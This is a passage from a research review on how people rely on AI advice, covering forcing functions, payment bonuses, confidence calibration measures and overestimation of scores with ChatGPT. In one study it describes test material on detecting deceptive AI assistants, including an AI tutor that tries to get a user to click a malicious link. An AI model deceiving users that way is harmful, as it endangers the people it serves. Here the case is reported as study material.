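Even a good confidence score is useless to someone who accepts every suggestion without thinking. Cognitive forcing functions are steps that interrupt a quick judgment and make the person think about the case. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for the same purpose.

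Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They tested three versions, in which people had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait for it to appear, or request it. Waiting gives people time to study the case before there is a suggestion to copy. Requesting advice lets people choose whether to see it, which may matter because people can resist advice they feel is imposed on them (*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, 2024).

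Forcing functions reduced overreliance compared with showing an explanation beside each suggestion. But participants gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced it most. People with a high need for cognition, a tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, also benefited more than those who dislike such thinking and who might be most tempted to copy the AI.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment on psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among participants with a low need for cognition. In the face-matching research by Kokje and colleagues, giving advice on request also did not clearly improve overall accuracy compared with showing every answer.

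Forced waiting takes time on every case, even when the AI is right. Suppose a hospital delays each suggestion by 30 seconds and the AI is right 90% of the time. Its doctors would wait an average of five minutes in total for every wrong suggestion, and the delay would help them catch only some of those. They could examine the scan while they wait, but the delay doesn't require them to.

Another approach is to show only part of an explanation and let people complete the reasoning. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected the spelling and grammar of short texts. Everyone saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full explanation. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions. *AI Watchdog*, apparently describing the same research, adds that partial solutions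 worked better than no explanation but less well than complete solutions, so leaving parts out may not have been what helped.

*AI Watchdog* reports that, across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. Network paths and spelling are easy to check once someone points to the relevant part. A heatmap on an X-ray may show a doctor where the AI found a fracture, but it saves her little work if she still has to examine the whole image for fractures the AI missed.

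### Paying people to check

If checking takes effort, people may copy the AI because that is the sensible choice for them. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, argue that ordinary payment encourages this, since people earn the same for a right answer whether they worked it out or copied it. In their model, a person who wants to earn as much as possible for their effort accepts the AI's answer when

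*AI's chance of being right ≥ person's chance − effort ÷ (reward + penalty)*

Suppose a right answer earns six pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and solving the problem takes effort that the person values at one penny. He would be right 80% of the time if he solved it himself, and the AI is right 65% of the time. Solving earns him 0.80 × 6 − 1 = 3.8 pence on average and copying earns him 0.65 × 6 = 3.9, so he copies an AI that is 15 percentage points less accurate than he is, even if he knows all these numbers exactly.

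In the model, the remedy is a bonus for right answers that people work out themselves. The bonus offsets the effort when it equals that effort divided by the person's chance of being right, here 1 ÷ 0.80 = 1.25 pence. The problem also shrinks as the stakes rise. For a radiologist who cares a great deal about not missing a cancer, the penalty in the formula is large, so a little effort should hardly affect her decision.

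Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses on 180 people in the US, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. Each photograph appeared with the AI's answer, its confidence on a four-step scale and any bonus on offer. Participants could accept the answer with one choice or go to another screen, without the AI's answer on it, and classify the photograph themselves. Groups of 60 worked under three payment rules, each with the same maximum of £1.80:

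- Under ordinary payment, every right answer earned 6p.
- With a fixed bonus, every right answer earned 3p, plus 3p if the person had chosen to solve the problem.
- With a targeted bonus, every right answer earned 3p, plus 6p for solving it, but only when the AI's confidence was low.

Under ordinary payment, participants accepted the AI's answer without trying to solve the problem on 50.5% of photographs. The rate fell to 13.0% with the fixed bonus and 19.9% with the targeted one. These figures include correct suggestions, so they don't measure overreliance. The researchers chose ten photographs that people usually classified better than the AI, ten that the AI classified better and ten on which they were about equal. Each cell below gives the results for ordinary payment, the fixed bonus and the targeted bonus, in that order.

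| Photographs | Accepted without trying | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People better than the AI | 22%, 15%, 13% | 50%, 48%, 57% |
| About equal | 49%, 18%, 32% | 61%, 60%, 60% |
| AI better than people | 73%, 30%, 52% | 81%, 84%, 87% |

The first row is the closest measure of overreliance, and the targeted bonus reduced acceptance there by 9 points. It reduced acceptance by 21 points where the AI was better, so most of the suggestions people stopped accepting were worth accepting. Their accuracy on those photographs still rose, perhaps because some of them chose to solve the problem and then entered the answer they had just seen.

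Some participants said they did it to collect the bonus, which supports this explanation. By the researchers' measure, the rate was 17% under ordinary payment, 45% with the fixed bonus and 32% with the targeted one. The measure can't distinguish cheating from honestly reaching the AI's answer, so we don't know how many people cheated. But reliance probably fell less than the drop from 50.5% suggests.

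Overall accuracy was 64.3% under ordinary payment, 63.2% with the fixed bonus and 65.3% with the targeted bonus. Holstein and colleagues report the one-point gain from the targeted bonus as highly significant, with a test value of 5.04 from a weighted analysis. But the gain is only 0.09 standard deviations, and with 60 people in each group, an ordinary t-test gives a value of about 0.5, which could easily arise by chance. The gain in accuracy is therefore unproven. The fall in acceptance is more than ten times larger in standard deviations, and an ordinary test would readily detect it.

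The targeted bonus also made people slower. They completed 23.6 photographs on average, compared with 25.4 under ordinary payment and 26.9 with the fixed bonus, and they found the task more demanding than people on ordinary payment did. Multiplying these numbers by the accuracy figures gives about 15.4 correct photographs in five minutes with the targeted bonus and 16.3 with ordinary payment. An employer with many cases waiting might therefore prefer ordinary payment.

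### Showing the AI's two leading answers

A system can try to make checking easier instead of paying people for the effort. Xu and colleagues tried this by showing people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The questions covered reading comprehension, logic puzzles, expert science, factual searches and detecting deceptive AI assistants. The researchers used only questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence, because human help should be most valuable there. They report results for 122 of these questions, and the AI got 46 right and 76 wrong.

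Different people worked under each condition, and three answered each question. The table also includes the researchers' other method, which divides questions into subtasks.

| | AI right | AI wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without the suggestions | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| People with the two leading answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| Subtask method | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |
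| AI alone | 100% | 0% | 37.7% |

The two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right (95% interval 5.8 to 29.0). When the AI was wrong, the estimated gain was 5.3 points (95% interval −2.2 to 12.7), so there may have been no gain. People with the two answers were about as accurate as the AI alone.

Participants adopted an AI suggestion 61% of the time when the AI was wrong and 77% of the time when it was right, which Xu and colleagues see as evidence of overreliance. But the suggestions didn't make people less accurate on average, even when the AI was wrong. People got only 19.3% of those questions right without suggestions, so there were few right answers for a suggestion to change. Some people who adopted a suggestion were also right, presumably because one of the two suggestions was correct even though the AI's usual answer was wrong.

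The researchers also compared majority answers with and without the suggestions, this time on all 191 low-confidence questions. On 15 questions, both suggestions and the majority answer were wrong, although most people without the suggestions had been right. On another 20, one suggestion was right but the majority didn't choose it. In some cases, people seemed to fix on the first suggestion and neglect the second. The suggestions helped most with long texts, where they gave people something specific to look for.

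The experiment had no group that saw only one suggestion, so it doesn't show that two are better than one. The comparison group could search the internet and use other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on them completely, so it wasn't a true no-AI condition. Participants were not recruited as experts in the subjects, some of which would challenge a specialist.

### Dividing the question into subtasks

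In the subtask method, GPT-5-mini divided each question into smaller ones, about nine on average, and answered each with a confidence score. People had to answer the ones where its confidence was below 80% and could comment on the rest. The AI then combined everything into a final answer. Because the person doesn't make the final decision, the results show how well people can contribute to an AI's answer, not how well they use its advice.

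Overall, the subtask method was slightly less accurate than people without the suggestions, though the difference could be due to chance. But on 20 questions that require several separate facts, the method was right on 55%, compared with 45% for the majority of people without the suggestions and 30% for the AI alone. People could look up the missing facts, and the AI could combine them.

On reading comprehension, the method scored 62.5%, while people without the suggestions scored 37.5%. But the AI passed almost none of those subtasks to people and also scored 62.5% alone, so we can learn little about human help from this improvement.

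The subtask method failed on all 17 questions about deception. People who read whole conversations and answered for themselves got 9 of the 17 right by majority vote. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while discussing gardening. GPT-5-mini divided the task of judging this conversation into ten questions about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, with none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. A person who noticed the malicious link had no final decision in which to report it.

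## Confidence in each decision

A person's confidence ratings, like an AI's confidence scores, are most useful when they help identify errors. A radiologist who knows which of her readings are doubtful can ask a colleague to check those scans.

### Scoring ten answers

Suppose the medical student reads ten X-rays, gets six right and rates how likely each answer is to be right. Her teacher then warns her that students tend to be overconfident, so she rates the same answers again.

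| X-ray | Her answer | Rating before the warning | Rating after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 100% | 70% |
| 2 | right | 90% | 60% |
| 3 | right | 90% | 60% |
| 4 | right | 90% | 60% |
| 5 | right | 80% | 60% |
| 6 | right | 70% | 50% |
| 7 | wrong | 90% | 70% |
| 8 | wrong | 80% | 60% |
| 9 | wrong | 70% | 60% |
| 10 | wrong | 60% | 50% |

The simplest measure of calibration is mean confidence minus accuracy. Her accuracy was 60%. Her ratings averaged 82% before the warning, so she was overconfident by 22 percentage points. After the warning they averaged 60%, so the difference was zero. The difference can be zero even when individual ratings are poor, because overconfidence on some answers can cancel out underconfidence on others. With more answers, we could check each confidence level separately, for example whether she is right on 80% of the answers she rates at 80%.

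We can measure her metacognitive sensitivity by calculating the AUC, as we did for the AI's scores. We compare each of her six right answers with each of her four wrong ones, which gives 24 pairs. A pair counts as 1 if the right answer has the higher rating, as ½ if the ratings are equal and as 0 otherwise. Before the warning, the pairs add up to 18.5, so her AUC is 18.5 ÷ 24 = 0.77. After the warning, they add up to 12, so her AUC is 0.50. She has stopped being overconfident on average, but her ratings no longer help anyone find her errors.

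The opposite can also happen. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the example of someone who rates every right answer at 100% and every wrong one at 99%. If the student had done this, her AUC would have been a perfect 1, but she would have been overconfident by almost 40 points.

The Brier score combines both properties in one number:

*Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²*

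The Brier score is the average squared difference between a person's confidence in each answer and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Someone who rates every answer at 50% gets 0.25. The student's score was 0.246 before the warning and 0.244 after it. A reader who saw only the Brier score would conclude that almost nothing had changed.

### Why accuracy affects these scores

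AUC usually rises with accuracy, and AI usually changes accuracy. A difference between a person's AUC when she works alone and when she works with AI may therefore partly reflect the change in accuracy.

Guessing is one reason AUC can rise with accuracy even when people are no better at judging what they know. For example, a doctor who always knows when she is guessing might recognize the answer on 40 of 100 X-rays and rate her confidence in those at 100%. On the other 60, she guesses between two options, rates her confidence at 50% and gets half right. She has 70 right answers, but 30 are lucky guesses, which count half because they have the same rating as her errors. Her AUC is therefore (40 + ½ × 30) ÷ 70 = 0.79. On an easier set of 100, she recognizes 80 answers and guesses 20, so she gets 90 right and her AUC is (80 + ½ × 10) ÷ 90 = 0.94.

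Servajean and Servajean point out more generally that a person's ability on the task determines how much information she has for rating her confidence. Two people may therefore differ in sensitivity only because they differ in skill. *How to measure metacognition* cites Nelson's 1984 requirement that a measure of this kind should have no built-in relation to task performance.

Meta-d′ is an attempt to meet this requirement. It builds on d′, which we used earlier to measure discrimination between good and bad suggestions. Here, d′ compares how often a reader calls broken bones broken with how often she calls intact bones broken.

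Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the reader's confidence ratings. An ideal observer uses all the information behind an answer when rating it. We can compare the two values by dividing one by the other:

*M-ratio = meta-d′ ÷ d′*

Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, an ideal reader with a d′ of 1 is right 69% of the time and has an AUC of 0.66, while one with a d′ of 2 is right 84% of the time and has an AUC of 0.80. If a real reader has a d′ of 2 but an AUC of only 0.66, her ratings look like those of an ideal reader with a d′ of 1, so her meta-d′ is about 1 and her M-ratio about 0.5. An M-ratio of 1 would mean that she used all the available information. Researchers need far more than ten answers to estimate an M-ratio.

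Even this correction is imperfect. Servajean and Servajean note that recent work challenges the long-held view that M-ratio is independent of both skill and average confidence. Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* and found all of them valid and most similarly precise. M-ratio did well but tended to overcorrect slightly. Like most of the measures, it also had poor reliability, so the same person could get quite different scores on different occasions.

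AI advice adds another problem, because the information behind an answer no longer comes only from the person. If a doctor copies an AI with a d′ of 2 without looking at the X-rays, her answers will also have a d′ of 2, but she can't tell which of them are wrong, so her M-ratio will be about zero. She may still judge her own readings as well as ever. If the screen shows the AI's confidence scores and she repeats them as her own ratings, her M-ratio will instead measure how well those scores distinguish the AI's correct answers from its errors. A change in M-ratio between a phase without AI and a phase with it is therefore weak evidence that the person's self-knowledge has changed.

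### What confidence in an assisted answer refers to

When someone working alone says she is 80% confident that an X-ray shows a fracture, her meaning is fairly clear. With an AI's answer on the screen, she might mean that she can see the fracture herself, or that she can't see it but knows the AI is usually right. Her rating might also be high mainly because she and the AI agree.

The doctor in the earlier example of Bayes' rule should be 90% confident when the AI agrees with her, but only 63% confident when she switches to its answer. To find out what a confidence rating is based on, researchers would have to ask how confident she is before she sees the suggestion, how much confidence she has in the AI, and how confident she is in the final answer. Asking for her confidence before the suggestion brings a suggestion-first design close to a judgment-first one.

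In the face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, participants who had disagreed with the AI rated their confidence in their second decision from 1 to 7. Those who kept a right answer against wrong advice were more confident than those who kept a wrong answer or switched to one. But those who correctly switched to the AI's answer were no more confident than those who ended up wrong. Lower confidence was therefore a sign of error among the answers people kept, but apparently not among those they switched to.

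Kokje and colleagues see this as a sign that people are sceptical of advice that contradicts a judgment they have already formed. But some loss of confidence would also be reasonable, because someone who switches still has her own evidence against the AI's answer, like the doctor who should be only 63% sure. Participants rated their confidence only after a disagreement, so the experiment doesn't show how confident they were when the AI agreed with them or when they saw its answer first.

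### Advice labelled as AI or human

In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) tested whether people judge their answers differently when they think the advice comes from a machine. In a suggestion-first design, 295 participants decided whether each of 80 faces was real or synthetic and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Every face came with a prediction, which one group believed came from an AI and the other from humans. The researchers had invented the predictions and made half of them wrong.

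Average meta-d′ was 0.13 in the AI group (95% interval 0.03 to 0.18) and 0.09 in the human group (0.04 to 0.18). These intervals overlap so much that there is no good evidence the label made a difference. Accuracy was also similar, at 66% and 67%.

Pearson and colleagues conclude that both groups had some ability to recognize their errors, and more confident judgments were indeed more accurate. But the meta-d′ values are very low. An ideal observer with a d′ of 0.13 would have an AUC of about 0.52, barely better than chance. Every participant received advice, so we can't tell whether the advice made their confidence ratings less informative.

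The reported d′ values were 0.87 for the AI group and 0.94 for the human group, which would make the M-ratios about 0.15 and 0.10. These ratios are hard to interpret because the researchers counted a right answer with correct guidance as a hit and a wrong answer with incorrect guidance as a false alarm. Defined this way, d′ measures how well people told correct guidance from incorrect guidance, although the researchers present it as the ability to tell real faces from synthetic ones.

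The agreement rates support this reading. Participants agreed with 76% of the correct predictions and 43% of the incorrect ones. These rates give a d′ of 0.87, close to the 0.90 reported for the whole sample, and a response bias of −0.26, close to the reported −0.28. Pearson and colleagues interpret the bias as a tendency to answer "real", but it probably shows a tendency to agree with the guidance. If they calculated meta-d′ from the same definitions, it has the same problem.

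### Confidence in oneself and in the AI

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) measured people's confidence in themselves and in the AI separately. Participants planned four events, such as a camping trip and a dinner party, and rated both kinds of confidence on a seven-point scale before and after each plan. In the first study, 200 people could request a plan written by GPT-4, and they did so for 81% of the events. In the second, the researchers randomly chose 146 of 300 people to receive advice on the second and third events. Everyone planned the first and fourth alone.

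GPT-4 also scored the participants' plans by how many steps of a model plan they contained. In the first study, plans contained 55% of the steps when people had requested advice and 27% when they had not. Among people who requested advice, those who had been more confident in themselves wrote slightly less complete plans. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that the AI's output disrupts metacognitive calibration, meaning the relationship between confidence and performance. That relationship is closer to what this report calls sensitivity, since a seven-point rating can't match a percentage of steps.

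There is a simpler explanation. People gave these ratings before they saw the advice, and the less confident ones then copied more of the AI's detailed plan. Their plans would therefore be more complete even if they had judged their own ability perfectly. Among people who declined advice, the relationship between confidence and completeness was positive, as we would expect, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

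The second study is a better test because people didn't choose whether to receive advice. More confident people wrote more complete plans, and the researchers found no evidence that advice changed this relationship. But completeness can be a poor measure of quality. The researchers had removed important steps from the AI's plans, and people with advice included 18% of those steps, compared with 25% for people without it.

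Receiving advice increased people's confidence in the AI. Colombatto and colleagues report that it also increased people's confidence in themselves, but the estimated effect was almost exactly zero for someone with average confidence beforehand. They infer the increase from a weaker relationship between people's ratings before and after planning. That weaker relationship could mean that advice raised the ratings of people who had been unsure and lowered those of people who had been confident. People who copied more of the advice were somewhat more confident in themselves afterward, but they chose how much to copy, so copying may not have caused the difference.

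The wording of the question adds to the difficulty, because someone who has copied most of a plan and is then asked how confident she was "in planning this event" might think of her own skill or of the finished plan. There was no sign that the advice had changed how people saw their unaided ability. Before the fourth event, which everyone planned alone, those who had received advice earlier were about as confident in themselves as those who hadn't.

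### Different kinds of help

The type of help may determine whether people become overconfident or underconfident. In *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, Cheatle and Banks (2026) gave people different levels of support with memory and judgment while they made diagnostic decisions. Confidence matched accuracy most closely among people who worked without help. People who handed over only judgment became overconfident, while those who handed over both memory and judgment became underconfident.

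These results are evidence against the claim that AI always makes people overconfident. But people's calibration can get worse even if they judge their own ability as well as before. If AI help raises a doctor's accuracy from 70% to 90% and she remains 70% confident, she goes from perfectly calibrated to 20 points underconfident. She still knows how accurate she is alone, but hasn't accounted for how much the AI improves her answers.

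### Confidence when the AI is wrong

A wrong suggestion could make people more confident if they trust it, or less confident if it contradicts what they think. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this with questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that the language model Step 3.5 Flash almost always got wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions and could always decline to answer.

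In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a replication, the rates were 44% and 3%. In another experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as in a suggestion-first design, and the rates were 35% without AI and 1% with it.

Only one of the five experiments measured confidence. Its 812 participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The average rating was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with access to the mostly wrong AI, but the share of questions that people answered correctly fell from 28% to 10%.

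Some participants in this experiment earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Under this rule, answering pays on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%. People with AI had an average confidence of 73.5 and declined 2% of the time, which made sense given their ratings, but those ratings were far too high. People without AI had an average confidence of 37.7 but declined only 21% of the time, so by their own estimates they probably answered too often.

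Participants may have been used to AI systems that are right far more often than this one, in which case some of their trust was reasonable. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent if the AI were usually right.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. In their experiments, people solved seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. They could consult ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting one on others. In the first two experiments, each person gave only one overall confidence rating, so the results don't show how confident people were on the puzzles where the AI was wrong.

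In the third experiment, 450 people rated their confidence in every answer. Their average confidence was 82.2% when the AI was available and 77.5% on a single puzzle without it. Confidence did not differ significantly between puzzles the AI got right and those it got wrong, so people seem to have been about five percentage points more confident with a wrong AI than with none. The averages with the AI available include puzzles on which people didn't consult it, so the difference may be larger among those who did.

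| | Average confidence | Right answers | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcoccia and colleagues, no AI | 29.6% | 28% | +2 |
| AI mostly wrong | 75.9% | 10% | +66 |
| No AI, with payment | 37.7% | 33% | +5 |
| AI mostly wrong, with payment | 73.5% | 17% | +57 |
| Shaw and Nave, no AI | 77.5% | 53% | +25 |
| AI right | about 82% | 74% | +8 |
| AI wrong | about 82% | 38% | +44 |

The percentages of right answers for Marcoccia and colleagues count unanswered questions as not right, so the differences only approximate overconfidence. Confidence rose much more in their experiment than in Shaw and Nave's, perhaps because few people remember such small details from a film. Someone solving a puzzle alone usually finds an answer that seems right, so there is less room for the AI to raise their confidence.

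In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people's confidence ratings still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. On puzzles with the AI available, each additional 10 points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of being right, after controlling for whether the AI was right. But the ratings were little help in identifying the puzzles the AI got wrong.

Half of the participants in that experiment earned money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. When they consulted the AI and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other participants. But the two groups' confidence ratings did not reliably differ. People can evidently become more careful about an AI's answers without reporting different confidence in their decisions.

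Confidence can also fall after people talk with an AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants answered survey questions and later discussed some of them with an AI assistant. Their average confidence on the final questions they discussed fell from 95% before the conversation to 81% after it. They were right 71% of the time afterward, so they were still overconfident by 10 points. Part of the fall may be because ratings that start near 100% have little room to rise.

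These participants had stated an answer before the conversation, while those in the other two papers could consult the AI before answering. A wrong suggestion might raise people's confidence when they don't yet have an answer and lower it when it contradicts one they have already given. To test this, researchers would need to give people the same wrong suggestions either before or after they answer, and record their confidence.

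## People's estimates of their overall score

### From single answers to a total

After her 20 X-rays, the medical student in our example guessed that she had got 17 right. She could have added up her confidence in the single answers, which comes to 16. Or she could have started from a belief about herself, such as that she usually gets nine in ten right, and expected 18. If she gives each figure some weight, her estimate will fall between them:

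*global self-estimate = w × (sum of confidence in single answers) + (1 − w) × (score expected beforehand)*

With a weight *w* of one half, this gives 17. Nobody computes such a sum in their head, but the formula illustrates two ways a global self-estimate can go wrong. The student may have been too sure of her individual answers, or she may have started with too high an opinion of herself.

In *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence*, Rouault, Dayan and Fleming (2019) studied how people estimate their overall performance without help. In three experiments, people made series of simple visual judgments and then assessed their performance as a whole. When they received no feedback, their overall assessments followed their confidence in the individual judgments. They also rated themselves lower without feedback than with it, although they performed equally well.

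An AI can affect people's estimates of their overall score in two ways. Its suggestions can raise their confidence in single answers, as the previous section showed, and their beliefs about the AI's accuracy also affect the score they expect. If the student thinks the AI reads 95% of X-rays correctly and plans to follow it, she can expect 19 right answers out of 20 before she has seen any of the X-rays. If the AI is right only 75% of the time, she will overestimate her score even if she knows exactly how good she is alone.

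### Twenty reasoning questions with ChatGPT

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate a score they had achieved with an AI's help. Their paper, *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, appeared in a journal in 2026 as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*.

In Study 1, 246 people in the US answered 20 multiple-choice reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test, with ChatGPT-4o in a panel beside each question. They had to send ChatGPT at least one message before answering, so the design was close to suggestion-first, except that participants chose what to ask. They rated their confidence in each answer, and at the end they estimated how many questions they had solved "using the AI", which is an estimate of their assisted score.

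Participants got 13.0 questions right on average and estimated 16.5, a signed error of +3.5. Nobody scored more than 16, so the average estimate was higher than anyone's actual score. Before the task, participants had expected to get 16.0 right with the AI. After answering all 20 questions, they raised their estimate by only half a point, which made it less accurate.

Much of the error may have come from overestimating ChatGPT. On its own, ChatGPT averaged 13.7 over 100 runs, but participants afterward estimated that it would have scored 17.7 on average. (The 17.7 is somewhat too high, because the estimates vary so much that some participants must have entered numbers above 20.) A participant who copied most of ChatGPT's answers and believed 17 or 18 of its answers were right could reasonably estimate their own score at 16 or 17. When Fernandes and colleagues asked participants how they had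 used ChatGPT, 59% described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer.

To find out how much the AI had helped, Fernandes and colleagues compared their participants with 3,543 people who had answered the same questions without help in an earlier study by Jansen and others (2021). Those people averaged 9.5, so ChatGPT seems to have added about 3.5 points. Fernandes and colleagues also concluded from this comparison that the tendency to overestimate was about twice as strong with AI. But the earlier sample was not a control group, because its members took part at a different time and were asked a slightly different question about their total, one that didn't mention AI.

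### The same questions with and without AI

Study 2 included its own no-AI group. The researchers recruited 500 new participants, half to work with ChatGPT and half without it. They promised an extra 50 pence to those whose estimates closely matched their scores, though everyone received it in the end. The promise made it harder to attribute poor estimates to low motivation.

| | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate | Signed error |
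|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, 246 people with ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 | +3.5 |
| Study 2, 245 people with ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | +3.8 |
| Study 2, 207 people without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | +3.9 |

In Study 2, people with ChatGPT scored 3.6 points higher than people without it and estimated their scores 3.5 points higher. Both groups therefore overestimated by almost the same amount. We calculate from the published averages and test values that the AI changed the signed error (estimated minus actual score) by −0.1 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.9 to +0.7. A modest effect in either direction is possible, but Study 2 does not support the doubling that Study 1 suggested.

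People overestimated their total scores whether or not they used AI. In the direct comparison, people with AI got more questions right but were no better at judging their totals. The comparison doesn't show that AI caused the overestimation, so it doesn't support the title of Aalto University's news release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*.

The two groups in Study 2 may also differ in ways unrelated to AI. The researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people in the no-AI group but only 5 of the 250 in the ChatGPT group, and most of these 48 had finished too quickly. This removed most people who rushed in the no-AI group, but waiting for ChatGPT may have slowed equally hasty people enough to keep them in the analysis.

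Participants in Study 1 also estimated what they would have scored without AI. Their average estimate was 11.6, both before and after the task. People in Study 2 who worked without AI estimated afterwards that they had scored 13.6 on average, but their actual average was 9.7. The two studies differed in other ways, including payment, but these results are some evidence that using ChatGPT for one session doesn't inflate people's opinion of their own ability.

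### Low scorers and high scorers

The Dunning–Kruger effect is the tendency of people with low scores to overestimate themselves the most. In its classic form, people with the highest scores also underestimate themselves. Fernandes and colleagues looked for the effect by dividing the participants in Study 1 into four groups by score. The groups are unequal in size because many people had the same score.

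| Performance group in Study 1 | People | Average score | Average estimate | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 110 | 10.8 | 15.3 | +4.5 |
| Second | 59 | 14.0 | 17.4 | +3.4 |
| Third | 55 | 15.0 | 17.4 | +2.4 |
| Highest | 22 | 16.0 | 17.7 | +1.7 |

The lowest-scoring group overestimated their score by 2.8 points more than the highest-scoring group. This looks like a Dunning–Kruger effect, except that the highest-scoring group overestimated too. The same pattern appeared in both groups of Study 2, but it was weaker with ChatGPT. The difference in signed error between the lowest and highest scorers was 0.73 standard deviations with ChatGPT and 1.42 without it.

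Fernandes and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the effect disappeared with AI. They argue that a general tendency to overestimate could produce these averages alone, and they use a Bayesian model to separate that tendency from how poorly people's estimates follow their skill. In the model, estimates followed skill poorly only among people without AI. Whether the effect disappeared therefore depends on how it is defined, since low scorers still overestimated most. Random variation in the scores can produce part of such a pattern.

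The researchers offer another interpretation, that the AI made people "equally skilled yet unaware" of their performance. This fits the scores in Study 2, which varied less with ChatGPT (a standard deviation of 2.4 points) than without AI (3.6 points). If nearly everyone accepts the same answers from the AI, few people will score unusually low or high.

Aalto University also reports a "reversal" of the Dunning–Kruger effect, because participants who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI overestimated their scores more. In both studies, the correlation between self-rated technical understanding of AI and signed error was about 0.2, accounting for roughly 4% of the variation between people. This finding is separate from the Dunning–Kruger effect, which concerns people's test scores, and self-rated technical understanding was almost unrelated to those scores. People who rate their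 knowledge of AI highly may simply rate themselves highly on most things, including their test results, so there is no good reason to think that learning about AI made them overconfident.

### When the AI shows its reasoning

Many AI systems now display a reasoning trace, a written account of steps toward an answer. Reading one might help people notice a weak argument and lower their estimate of their score, but it might also make a wrong answer look well supported. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) compared three displays in an experiment where 559 people in the US answered ten law-school reasoning questions.

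One group saw only the AI's answer. Another saw the answer with a short summary of the reasoning. The third saw the full reasoning trace first, and saw the answer only if they pressed a button. Everyone had to consult the AI on every question and estimated their assisted score at the end. As in Study 2 of the earlier research, the researchers promised extra money for an accurate estimate and paid it to all participants.

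| Display | AI model | People | Average score out of 10 | Average estimate | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | GPT-5 | 187 | 6.2 | 7.9 | +1.7 |
| Summary and answer | GPT-5 | 189 | 6.1 | 8.1 | +2.0 |
| Full trace, then answer | gpt-oss-20b | 183 | 5.5 | 7.9 | +2.4 |

People who saw full traces overestimated their scores by 0.7 questions more than people who saw only answers, a statistically significant difference. The difference arose because the full-trace group got fewer questions right but gave practically the same estimates as the other group.

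We can't tell whether the length of the trace caused this. GPT-5 provides only summaries of its reasoning, so the researchers used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, for the full traces. They chose questions on which both models got five of ten right. This matched the models' accuracy, but not how clearly or persuasively they write. The button is another difference, since some people may have settled on an answer from the trace alone.

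The comparison between the answer alone and the summary is cleaner, because both groups used GPT-5 and saw its answer without pressing a button. The summary had no reliable effect on people's scores, their estimates of those scores, or the difference between the two. It raised their trust in the AI from 3.6 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and they found the interaction more interesting and exciting.

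Fernandes and colleagues suggest that this appeal leads people to overestimate their scores because they take a pleasant, fluent exchange as a sign that they are doing well. Overestimation differed by 0.7 questions between the full-trace and answer-only groups, and in the researchers' statistical model, appeal accounts for about 0.14 of that difference. Even this small share is uncertain because participants rated the appeal after estimating their scores, so thinking they had done well may have made them like the system more.

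The choice of questions also limits what we can conclude about overestimation in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately included questions that both models got wrong, and the AI was right on only half of the final set. People who expected the AI to be right as often as it usually is would have overestimated their scores here, but might have estimated them accurately on a more typical set.

### What the estimates follow

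Both sets of experiments recorded people's confidence in individual answers, so we can compare it with their estimates of their overall score. The table below shows all values as percentages. For the first three rows, we calculated average confidence from the published averages for right and wrong answers.

| Group | Actual score | Average confidence in single answers | Global self-estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
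| Study 1, with ChatGPT | 65% | 81% | 83% |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT | 67% | 85% | 86% |
| Study 2, without AI | 49% | 75% | 68% |
| Answer only | 62% | 81% | 79% |
| Summary and answer | 61% | 83% | 81% |
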